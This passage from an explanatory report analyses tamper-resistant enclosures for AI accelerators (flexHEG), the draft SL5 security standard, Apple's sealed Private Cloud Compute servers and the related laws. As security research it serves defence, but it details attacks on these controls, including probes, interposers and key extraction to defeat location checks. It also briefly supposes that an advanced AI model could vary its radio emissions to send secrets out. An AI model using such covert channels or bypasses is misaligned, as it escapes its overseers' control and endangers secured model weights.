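These figures overstate the need for repairs, because a restart clears many faults and others occur in cables or switches outside the enclosure. If one interruption in ten required a new GPU, a sealed rack would lose about one GPU a year, or five or six over five years.

The owner could install spares before sealing the rack, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. Six spares would add about 8% to the number of GPUs. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulations require it, so spares alone could use up the budget. Spares would also work better in an NVL72 than in Google's systems. The NVL72's GPUs communicate through central switches, so the rest can continue when one fails, whereas Google's accelerators form a grid, in which a failed chip disrupts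 the routes between its neighbours.

Deployment time is a reason to prefer a large enclosure. The study estimates that adding flexHEG to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Fitting separately made parts to existing accelerators might take two to four years if it went smoothly. The study's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, which a project started in April 2025 would reach only at the fast end of that range.

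If the enclosure is fitted late, an attacker could divert or alter accelerators before they are sealed. A shield built into the chip protects it from an earlier stage. Designers could combine the two, with the outer case keeping microscopes and ion beams away from the inner shield. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such layers could monitor each other, so that an attack on one triggers both responses.

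### Getting 1,200 watts through the wall

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names cooling and fast data links as obstacles to sealing modern accelerators, because heat and data both have to cross the enclosure. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W of heat. Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to remove that heat from a liquid-cooled accelerator.

A thin shield could lie between the chip and its cold plate, leaving all the plumbing outside, but it would have to conduct heat very well. The B200's two large dies have a combined area of about 1,600 square millimetres, so even 5 micrometres of polymer would make them about 19 °C hotter, according to the formula used for AMD's shield. The capacitive cover that Immler and colleagues built is about 50 times as thick and would add hundreds of degrees. A silicon shield therefore suits this position much better than a flexible mesh.

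Alternatively, the enclosure could contain the cold plate, with coolant pipes passing through the wall. Water absorbs about 4,200 joules per kilogram for each degree it warms, so removing 1,200 W with a 10 °C rise takes 1,200 ÷ (4,200 × 10) = 0.029 kg of water a second, or 1.7 litres a minute. At 1 metre a second, that flow requires a pipe about 6 mm wide, 20 times the width of the smallest holes Immler's team drilled. The study suggests putting a barrier in the pipe that lets liquid through but stops a probe. The owner would still control the coolant's temperature and could chill the memory before an attack, so the enclosure would need temperature sensors inside.

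A sealed loop avoids the open pipe by circulating coolant entirely within the enclosure and passing its heat through a metal plate in the wall to a second loop outside. The plate can be much larger than a chip, so it can also be much thicker. For a tray with four B200s, which give off 4,800 W, a steel plate 1 mm thick with an area of 0.1 square metres would add only about 3 °C, plus a few degrees for the water on either side. A polymer mesh 0.1 mm thick would add another 24 °C, so the designer might need a bigger plate or another way to detect drilling, such as a pressure sensor in the loop. The loop also needs a pump, which nobody could replace without opening the enclosure.

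Air cooling needs far larger openings. Removing 1,200 W takes about 66 litres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C, and at 5 metres a second that flow needs an opening of about 130 square centimetres. Petrie and Aarne propose filling such an opening with metal-coated foam, which would block any straight path into the enclosure. A radio sensor could monitor the foam's shape for damage.

### Encrypting the links

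Accelerators constantly exchange data, and an owner who could read or alter that traffic wouldn't need to open the enclosure. The guarantee processor therefore has to encrypt all data leaving the enclosure and check all data entering it.

The study proposes AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that uses a secret key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines each bit of data with one bit of the stream, and the receiver generates the same stream to recover the data. The hardware can prepare the stream before the data arrives, so encryption adds little delay. The sender also attaches an authentication code, which reveals any change to the data in transit. The sender must never reuse a counter value with the same key, because a single reuse can expose the secret used to compute the authentication codes.

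Encryption also determines which accelerators can work together. Each guarantee processor creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to approved devices, encrypted with their public keys. An accelerator outside the approved group can't decrypt the data it receives, which lets the parties enforce a limit on cluster size. But because each sender uses one key for all its recipients, an attacker who breaks into one enclosure can read everything that its partners send under those keys, and could forge messages from them.

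Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, and NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, carries 900 GB/s. Encrypting NVLink traffic would therefore take 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3% of the H100's capacity. They use this percentage as a rough guide to the power and board space that separate encryption circuits would need.

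| What the enclosure contains | Fastest link that crosses the wall | Cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die without its HBM | HBM, about 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| One or more accelerators, with NVLink switches outside | NVLink, 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Accelerators and their NVLink switches | PCIe, 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

The study's favoured design places the guarantee processor in the network card. These cards already contain encryption circuits that handle up to 100 GB/s, and data-centre owners can replace them without help from the accelerator's maker. In an NVL72, however, NVLink traffic goes to switches in separate trays and bypasses the network card. If the enclosure surrounded only a tray, most of the traffic between GPUs would cross its wall unchecked, unless the GPUs encrypted it themselves. A network-card design therefore fits best with an enclosure around the whole rack, which is the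 hardest size to maintain.

A less powerful guarantee processor could authenticate only a random sample of the data. If it checked one block in 100, an attacker who altered 500 blocks would have a 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, chance of escaping detection. The data would no longer be secret, and an attacker who needed to change only one block would usually succeed.

### Disabling the accelerator

An owner who wants computing power may not care about losing the keys, so the study lists several ways to destroy the accelerator itself. The table also lists erasing the startup code and using a detonator.

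| Method | Change to the hardware | Can the owner reverse it? | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the startup code | Little or none to the die | Yes, with a copy of the code and a way to load it | No special risk |
| Discharge capacitors into the chip | Extra circuits on the board | No, if the surge reaches enough of the chip | Technicians need protection from the stored charge |
| Connect antifuses | Thousands or millions built into the die | No, unless the attacker can repair the connections | Little risk to people |
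| Ignite nanothermite | A reactive layer on the chip | No | Intense heat and possible fire |
| Fire a detonator | A modified heatsink or support | No, if it breaks the die | Explosives permits and a case that contains the blast |

The capacitors charge during normal operation. When a sensor trips, a switch connects them to the chip and applies far more voltage than the chip's circuits can tolerate. This method suits existing accelerators because it does not require changes to the main die. However, an attacker could try to cut the connection before the switch closes. Capacitors also slowly lose their charge when the power is off, so a stored accelerator would need a battery as well.

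An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that a high voltage permanently closes. The designer would spread antifuses through the die and make the chip work only if they stayed open. Once they had closed, an attacker would have to repair a huge number of tiny connections. The chip maker has to include the antifuses in the original design, so this method can't be used on accelerators already in use.

Nanothermite is a mixture of very fine particles that burns at high temperature when ignited by a small electrical pulse. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental. Its heat would damage the die directly, but the nanothermite would be a fire hazard on every accelerator.

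*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the Security BSides conference in Las Vegas, argues for commercial detonators because they are cheap and already proven in industry. With a licensed explosives contractor, the project tested eight arrangements on NVIDIA P100 GPUs, a model from 2016. Four destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three had no effect or an unclear one. The talk calls the method reliable, but the results depended heavily on the arrangement, and a single trial of each can't establish how often a successful one would fail. Connecting the detonator to tamper sensors was left for future work, as was the certified containment that would let people ship and handle the device without special permits.

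Destroying the compute die may leave the memory stacks beside it intact, so an accelerator that holds valuable weights would still have to encrypt them and erase the key.

### False alarms in 100,000 accelerators

The study calls for infrequent false alarms but doesn't set a rate. Suppose each sealed accelerator has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, and each alarm destroys it. An owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 a year, worth $4 million at an assumed price of $40,000 each. The table compares this rate with higher ones, including the one in ten years from the earlier example of a 10,000-accelerator cluster.

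| Yearly chance of a false alarm | Accelerators lost in the first year | Cost in the first year | Share lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | $400 million | 41% |
| 1% | 1,000 | $40 million | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | $4 million | 0.5% |

A rate of 1% would use up roughly the whole 5% that Petrie and Aarne think owners might accept under regulation, leaving little or nothing to pay for the enclosures. So the target has to be closer to 0.1%.

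Confirming such a low rate takes a large trial. If the true rate is r per year, the chance of no false alarms in T accelerator-years is about e^(−rT). For r = 0.001 and T = 3,000, this is e^(−3), or 5%. The maker would have to run 3,000 sealed accelerators for a year without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1% a year. By comparison, the radio-sensing trial by Staat and colleagues ran for ten days on one server.

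The calculation also treats the alarms as independent, but a failed cooling system or an earthquake could affect thousands of enclosures at once. If the enclosure surrounds a rack, every false alarm destroys 72 GPUs. The average loss stays the same if a rack has the same alarm rate as a single accelerator, but the rack's rate would probably be higher because it has more wall to monitor and more sensors.

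Designers could make the first response reversible, which would save many accelerators from being destroyed because of a faulty sensor. The enclosure might stop the accelerator and erase its keys after one alarm, then destroy the hardware only if a second sensor confirmed the attack. However, the delay would give an attacker time to disable the second sensor.

### What teams have built

Work on the guarantee processor has produced a prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption in fine detail. Different workloads draw power in different patterns, and the readings are difficult to falsify without modifying the hardware. The device sits outside the accelerator, so it can't examine the data or verify exactly what the accelerator calculated.

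TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Its recruitment post on LessWrong, by jonathan h, mentions sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests a design related to IBM's mesh. The post claims that the product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, so that attackers can't steal weights or disable governance mechanisms on the chip. It gives no test results to support this.

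Private Machines has a more mature product, but it is a general-purpose server, not one for accelerators. According to HashiCorp's listing, the sealed server keeps out unauthorised people even if they have physical access, and "even when compelled". That is close to what flexHEG needs, though it is the vendor's own claim.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists Happel's 2026 work on tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among the proposed ways to verify AI use. The paper instead proposes monitoring the network connections, which would produce evidence of how the owner used the accelerators without sealing each one. Neither method would cover accelerators that the owner never declared.

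These projects deal with separate parts of the problem. A more convincing test would give independent attackers several sealed accelerators running at full power, and permission to destroy them.

### Practising on a few chips

An owner of 100,000 accelerators can sacrifice some to practise defeating the tamper response. Each failed attempt may reveal where a sensor is or how quickly the response works, and the owner can change the method on the next device. Ruining 200 accelerators, or 0.2% of the stock, would cost $8 million at $40,000 each. A tamper response that defeats every early attempt could therefore fail once the owner has had enough practice.

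After that, the protection depends on how much work it takes to open each additional device. Suppose a trained team needs two days per accelerator. A hundred teams would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to open all 100,000. The study estimates that hardware remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years, so most of it would be too old by then. If practice reduced the time to a quarter of a day per accelerator, the same teams would finish in 250 days.

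A rack-sized enclosure has to be much harder to open than a chip-sized one to provide the same delay, because there are fewer enclosures to open. The same accelerators would fill only about 1,390 racks. If a sealed rack also took two days to open, the hundred teams would finish in four weeks.

People disagree about how hard it would be to modify the chips themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that the most advanced chips have features too small for common ion-beam tools. In comments on LessWrong, jonathan h replies that gallium ion beams can make edits as small as about 7 nanometres, and puts the H100's smallest features at 9 to 12 nanometres. His reply is weak evidence, because he took the H100 figure from the chatbot Claude and TamperSec benefits commercially if such attacks are practical.

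If each accelerator has a unique key, an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that accelerator, and the other parties can revoke the key. Unique keys don't help against a physical method of bypassing the guarantee processor, which would work on the next device whatever key it held. A secret shared by all devices, such as encrypted firmware, is more dangerous than a unique key because a single leaked copy would work on all of them.

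Tampering at scale is also harder to hide. Suppose a state secretly opens 5,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine 100 at random. If they recognise every broken enclosure, the chance that they find none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the state opens only 100, that chance rises to about 90%. Random inspection would therefore probably catch an attempt to unlock a large cluster, but it could easily miss the theft of one model's weights, which may require opening only a single accelerator.

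Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator could regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate any that stopped sending it. Ordinary faults would make this laborious, because at the rate of hardware interruptions in Meta's training run, about 40 of 100,000 accelerators would have a problem every day. A state could also hide a few attacks among these faults.

These protections do not stop a state from openly breaking its promise. Doing so would set off alarms, but rivals would have to respond before the state had unlocked enough accelerators to gain an advantage. A state with its own chip factories could also make accelerators without the enclosures.

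Petrie and colleagues write that flexHEG enclosures should resist even highly motivated states. Yet Petrie and Aarne concede that such attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate. They argue that flexHEG doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it costs most attackers more than they would gain. For early versions, Petrie and colleagues expect that people will still have to inspect the accelerators periodically. Inspectors would then need a register of who owns each accelerator and where it is, which the original concept was meant to make unnecessary.

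## Guarded rooms and sealed servers under the SL5 standard and at Apple

FlexHEG assumes that the attacker already has the accelerator and can work on it for years. An AI company that wants to protect its own models can instead try to keep attackers away from the hardware by putting the accelerators in a guarded room, limiting who may enter and checking every machine on the way in. This mostly avoids the cooling and repair problems of a sealed enclosure, since technicians can still open a server to replace a failed part, but the protection depends on the people who run the room.

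### Who wrote the SL5 standard, and which attacker it assumes

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out this approach in detail. Lisa Thiergart and five colleagues at the SL5 Task Force wrote version 0.1, a preliminary draft dated March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit project that began a year earlier. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft's acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and David Dalrymple, whose concept led to flexHEG, with the caveat that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

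The term "Security Level 5" (SL5) comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights, and means security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. The draft SL5 standard describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of published research. The covert project in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has a similar budget but owns the chips it wants to unlock, whereas the SL5 attacker has to break in, recruit an insider or alter the hardware before delivery.

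The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Nobody can build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip in six months, so the first draft of the standard focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

### Rooms, racks and cables

The rooms follow ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present, and they must escort everyone else. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden inside.

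Sensors cover the entry points and detect movement in the room. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, or within five if they are not. A running accelerator can't go into a safe, so the five-minute limit seems to apply. Five minutes is far too short to set up an ion beam, but it might be enough to fit a memory-bus interposer. Alarms and guards also don't protect against a technician who has permission to be there, so the draft relies on vetting and on the second person in the room.

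Systems that handle the weights sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network confined to one building. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave the enclave. If a model's weights take up 1 TB and the limit is 1 megabit a second, copying them out over the network takes 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 8 million seconds, or about three months. The draft standard does not specify the actual limit.

The SL5 draft requires cables that carry enclave traffic out of the guarded area to run through a protected distribution system, either a hardened conduit or a carrier with an alarm. This applies even to encrypted traffic, whereas US rules for secure rooms require such protection only for unencrypted traffic.

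The enclave's servers also go into shielded racks that weaken radio signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion. The draft proposes such strong shielding because a state could work out secrets from a server's emissions, and an advanced AI model might vary those emissions deliberately to send messages out. The task force hasn't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

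### Why radio shielding doesn't detect an intruder

A shielded rack and a tamper shield can both look like a metal box around a computer, but the rack is passive metal that stops signals from leaking out. Unlike a tamper shield, it does not trigger an alarm if someone drills into it.

The hole may not weaken the shielding. At 10 GHz, a radio wave is 3 cm long. The smallest hole that Immler's team drilled in their cover was 0.3 mm across, a hundred times narrower, so almost none of the signal would get through such a hole in 2 mm of steel. A technician measuring the rack's emissions would not detect it, though it is wide enough for a fine needle. Shielded racks also normally have openings of their own. Cooling air often enters through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, which blocks radio waves but would not stop a thin probe.

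A security mesh, by contrast, detects drilling, but its thin conductors aren't designed to contain radio signals, so IBM gave the 4758 both a mesh and a grounded metal shield. "Shielded enclosure" in a specification can mean either kind of protection, and a buyer should ask which.

### What the standard demands of the accelerator

The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It repeats each control and adds guidance for AI. The control on tampering, SR-9, reads: "Implement a tamper protection program for the system, system component, or system service."

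The added guidance is more specific about what to protect, saying that "AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves implement comprehensive tamper protection" and that this "extends to all contexts where confidential data exists in plaintext". An accelerator would therefore not meet the guidance if its security processor were well protected but its computing circuits were exposed, or if it kept unencrypted weights in unprotected HBM.

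The guidance states that "response mechanisms may include zeroization of sensitive data", which makes erasure optional. The draft sets no deadline for the response, no maximum size for an undetected hole and no FIPS level for the accelerator, although it requires level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. Each organisation chooses its mechanisms based on its risk assessment, so two companies could claim to meet SR-9 with very different hardware.

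That flexibility is reasonable inside a guarded room, where an accelerator mainly has to resist quick attacks with portable tools, but it does little to help buyers compare products.

No data-centre accelerator described so far clearly meets the control. The draft acknowledges gaps in current products and notes that makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. It also says that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the host processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code, whereas the standard calls for the accelerator to do this itself. NVIDIA's H100 keeps unencrypted weights in HBM without a tamper shield. AMD's Versal TR will have a shield, but it is a much smaller chip. The task force lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

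A guarded room doesn't protect against changes made before the accelerator arrives. The draft calls for chip makers to use anti-tamper techniques during design and manufacture, because a backdoor in the silicon could bypass every later defence. It also calls for buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, checking whether the host can read protected memory, whether attestation works and whether the chip rejects unsigned code. An accelerator with a backdoor could pass all three tests, so buyers should also inspect critical hardware physically, for instance with X-rays, before first use and periodically afterwards.

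### How Apple seals its AI servers

Apple already combines guarded buildings with sealed servers in Private Cloud Compute, a service that handles requests from iPhones and other Apple devices when a request needs a larger AI model than the device can run. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, can see the request. Unlike Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, Apple includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access in its threat model.

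Apple's checks start at the factory, where it inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Inspectors can later compare a suspicious server with these images to look for changes, such as a small part added to a board.

When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. These checks are meant to detect whether anyone opened or swapped the server on the way.

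A server that passes receives a certificate for its encryption keys. The keys derive from a secret built into the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's chips. An iPhone does not send data to a server without a valid certificate, so a substitute machine would receive no requests even if someone installed it.

EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit of this process, describes the ceremonies in which Apple issues the certificates. Members of three separate teams have to take part in each ceremony, so a dishonest employee would need accomplices in other teams. A ceremony may cover thousands of servers. Software runs five checks on each one, and a server that fails any of them doesn't get a certificate. Each ceremony also includes a check that the offline security modules that sign the certificates haven't signed any others between ceremonies.

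### What happens if the switch trips

Apple's announcement doesn't say how a server responds when its tamper switch trips. The server might erase its keys, shut down, or only record the event so that the teams reject the server on arrival. A record alone would expose a server opened in transit, but it wouldn't stop someone from probing a running machine.

Apple mentions no mesh, so the switch probably detects someone opening the case but not drilling into it. It resembles the cover and door sensors at level 3 of FIPS 140-3, but level 3 also requires immediate erasure, and Apple doesn't claim a FIPS level for the enclosure.

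Each time a server restarts, regardless of the switch, the Secure Enclave creates a new random key for the storage volume and discards the old one, which makes everything on the volume unreadable. Cutting the power therefore protects stored user data, but it doesn't by itself clear chilled working memory.

Apple also limits what an attacker gains from a compromised server that goes undetected. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the request contains nothing that identifies the sender, so the system can't steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Suppose one server in 10,000 is compromised and a user sends 1,000 requests a year, each to a random server. The chance that at least one request reaches a compromised server that year is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%.

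This protects prompts well but weights poorly, because every server that runs a model needs a copy of it, or part of a copy split across a group of servers. A thief who wants the model can take it from whichever machine is easiest to open.

### What outsiders can verify

Researchers can check much more of the software than of the hardware. Apple publishes the software for each production version and records its measurement in a public log. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in that log. Researchers can also run the software in a simulated server on a Mac. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces that Apple has extended its bug bounty to the service, and SecurityWeek reports rewards of $50,000 to $1 million.

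None of this lets a researcher examine a real server in a data centre. The factory images and the tamper switch remain inside Apple's process, and the outside observer's records aren't public. Outsiders have Apple's description and EY's opinion that the controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026.

EY's opinion covers how Apple prepares and certifies the servers, but not physical security at the sites run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which house some of them. Apple reviews those companies' audit reports once a year, but EY did not test whether their cameras and door controls worked. The report is written for Apple and certain customers and researchers, and it includes a notice that other readers should not rely on it.

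The arrangement may have changed for Apple's most capable model, though the only source for this is a hostile blog post. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* claims that Apple has moved the model to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, where the protection comes from NVIDIA's confidential computing, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. If so, requests to that model would rely on TDX, whose attestation the DDRop researchers forged with an interposer. Keeping interposers out would then depend on Google's staff and whatever hardware checks Apple imposes on them.

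### Seals, cameras and random inspection

A seal is useful only if an attacker can't replace it with a copy. Makers therefore give each one a unique number or a random pattern, such as glitter set in resin. The inspector photographs the pattern when sealing the case and compares the photo with the seal at each later visit. A mismatch shows that someone opened the case since the last visit, but not who did it or exactly when.

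Cameras can narrow that down if the recordings still exist. EY's report says Apple expects the companies that host its servers to record the access points and normally keep the images for 90 days. If inspectors check the seals every six months, the recordings from the first half of that period will normally be gone by the time they find a broken one. A camera at the door shows who went in, but not which server they opened.

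Inspecting every server is expensive, so inspectors may choose some at random. Suppose 100 of 10,000 servers, or 1%, have been altered, and inspectors examine 300. Each examined server has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 300 are unaltered is about 0.99^300, or 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server.

This assumes they recognise every alteration they see. If they recognise only half, the chance that examining any one server reveals an alteration falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the overall probability of discovery falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or 78%. The table shows the results for smaller attacks and weaker inspections.

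| Altered servers out of 10,000 | Inspectors recognise all alterations | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered server, the inspectors would have to examine 9,500 of the 10,000.

Repeated inspection helps if the alteration stays in place. With ten altered servers and a new random sample of 300 each month, the chance of finding at least one rises from 26% in a single inspection to 97% over a year. An attacker who undoes the alteration after a week is much less likely to be caught, and one who knows the sample in advance can avoid detection entirely. The inspectors therefore have to draw the sample themselves, shortly before the visit.

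Recognising an alteration is harder than the arithmetic implies. NIST has demonstrated a system in which a computer's maker stores a record of its components in the machine, and the buyer's software compares that record with the components it detects. This should expose a swapped part that reports a different identity, but it could miss an interposer, which passes the memory module's genuine identity through to the processor.

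*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) criticises much of the research on inspecting circuit boards because it often cites well-known tampering cases to justify new ways of measuring or imaging boards, but rarely discusses the implementation errors and weak security designs that made those cases possible. An inspector may find one modified board, but if the design lets anyone with access to the board bypass the startup check, another attacker can exploit the same weakness.

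Sealing servers also makes them harder to inspect. Opening one breaks the seal and trips the switch, so the server has to go through the whole certification process again. X-rays avoid this but may not show a small change on a crowded board, and they can't reveal altered firmware.

### When the operator is the suspect

A guarded room suits an operator who wants to keep the secret. An AI company protecting its weights from a foreign state has good reason to pay for guards, investigate alarms and report broken seals. The main weakness of a guarded room is insiders. Requiring two people for every visit makes betrayal harder and requires no change to the chip.

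The same measures fail when the operator is the suspect, because the operator employs the guards and controls the cameras. It can let its own technicians into the room and tell them to ignore the alarm. flexHEG's designers face this problem, and so does an AI company whose model runs on a customer's premises. Encryption alone doesn't solve it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2025) considers confidential computing a useful extra layer but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks.

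Apple promises to protect its users even from the company itself, but it runs most of the checks. The public software log and the outside observer reduce how much users have to trust Apple, but users still can't verify that the machine behind a certificate is physically intact.

Inspectors could make the approach work against a suspect operator by staffing the room themselves. They would need permanent access, their own cameras and the right to stop any server from leaving, which is close to what flexHEG was meant to avoid.

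A guarded room cannot protect an accelerator once it leaves the building through theft or resale. Only the protection built into the accelerator remains, and a thief has as much time to attack it as an owner would.

Resale matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that smugglers divert them on a large scale. One proposed remedy is for each chip to prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the signing key can be no more than 1,500 km away. But the test locates only the key, so a smuggler who extracts it can leave it in a small computer near the server and ship the chip anywhere. Location checks therefore also need tamper protection on the chip.

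### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require tamper-responsive hardware for AI accelerators. The closest proposal is the US Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025. As introduced, it would require location verification on export-controlled chips, make exporters report diversion or attempted tampering, and have the Commerce Department study further security mechanisms. It would not require a mesh, a sealed enclosure or key erasure, even though a smuggler who extracts the signing key could defeat the location check.

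The European Union's AI Act sets a broader requirement, that companies providing the most capable general-purpose models ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A guarded data centre could meet this requirement without any sensor on the chip. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the method.

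Cloud services sold to US agencies have to use cryptography validated under FIPS 140, but level 1 of the standard requires no tamper detection.

For now, an AI company that wants tamper protection has to require it in the purchase contract, as the SL5 draft recommends. It has to do so early, because the chipmaker must design the protection into the silicon before sending the chip for manufacture.
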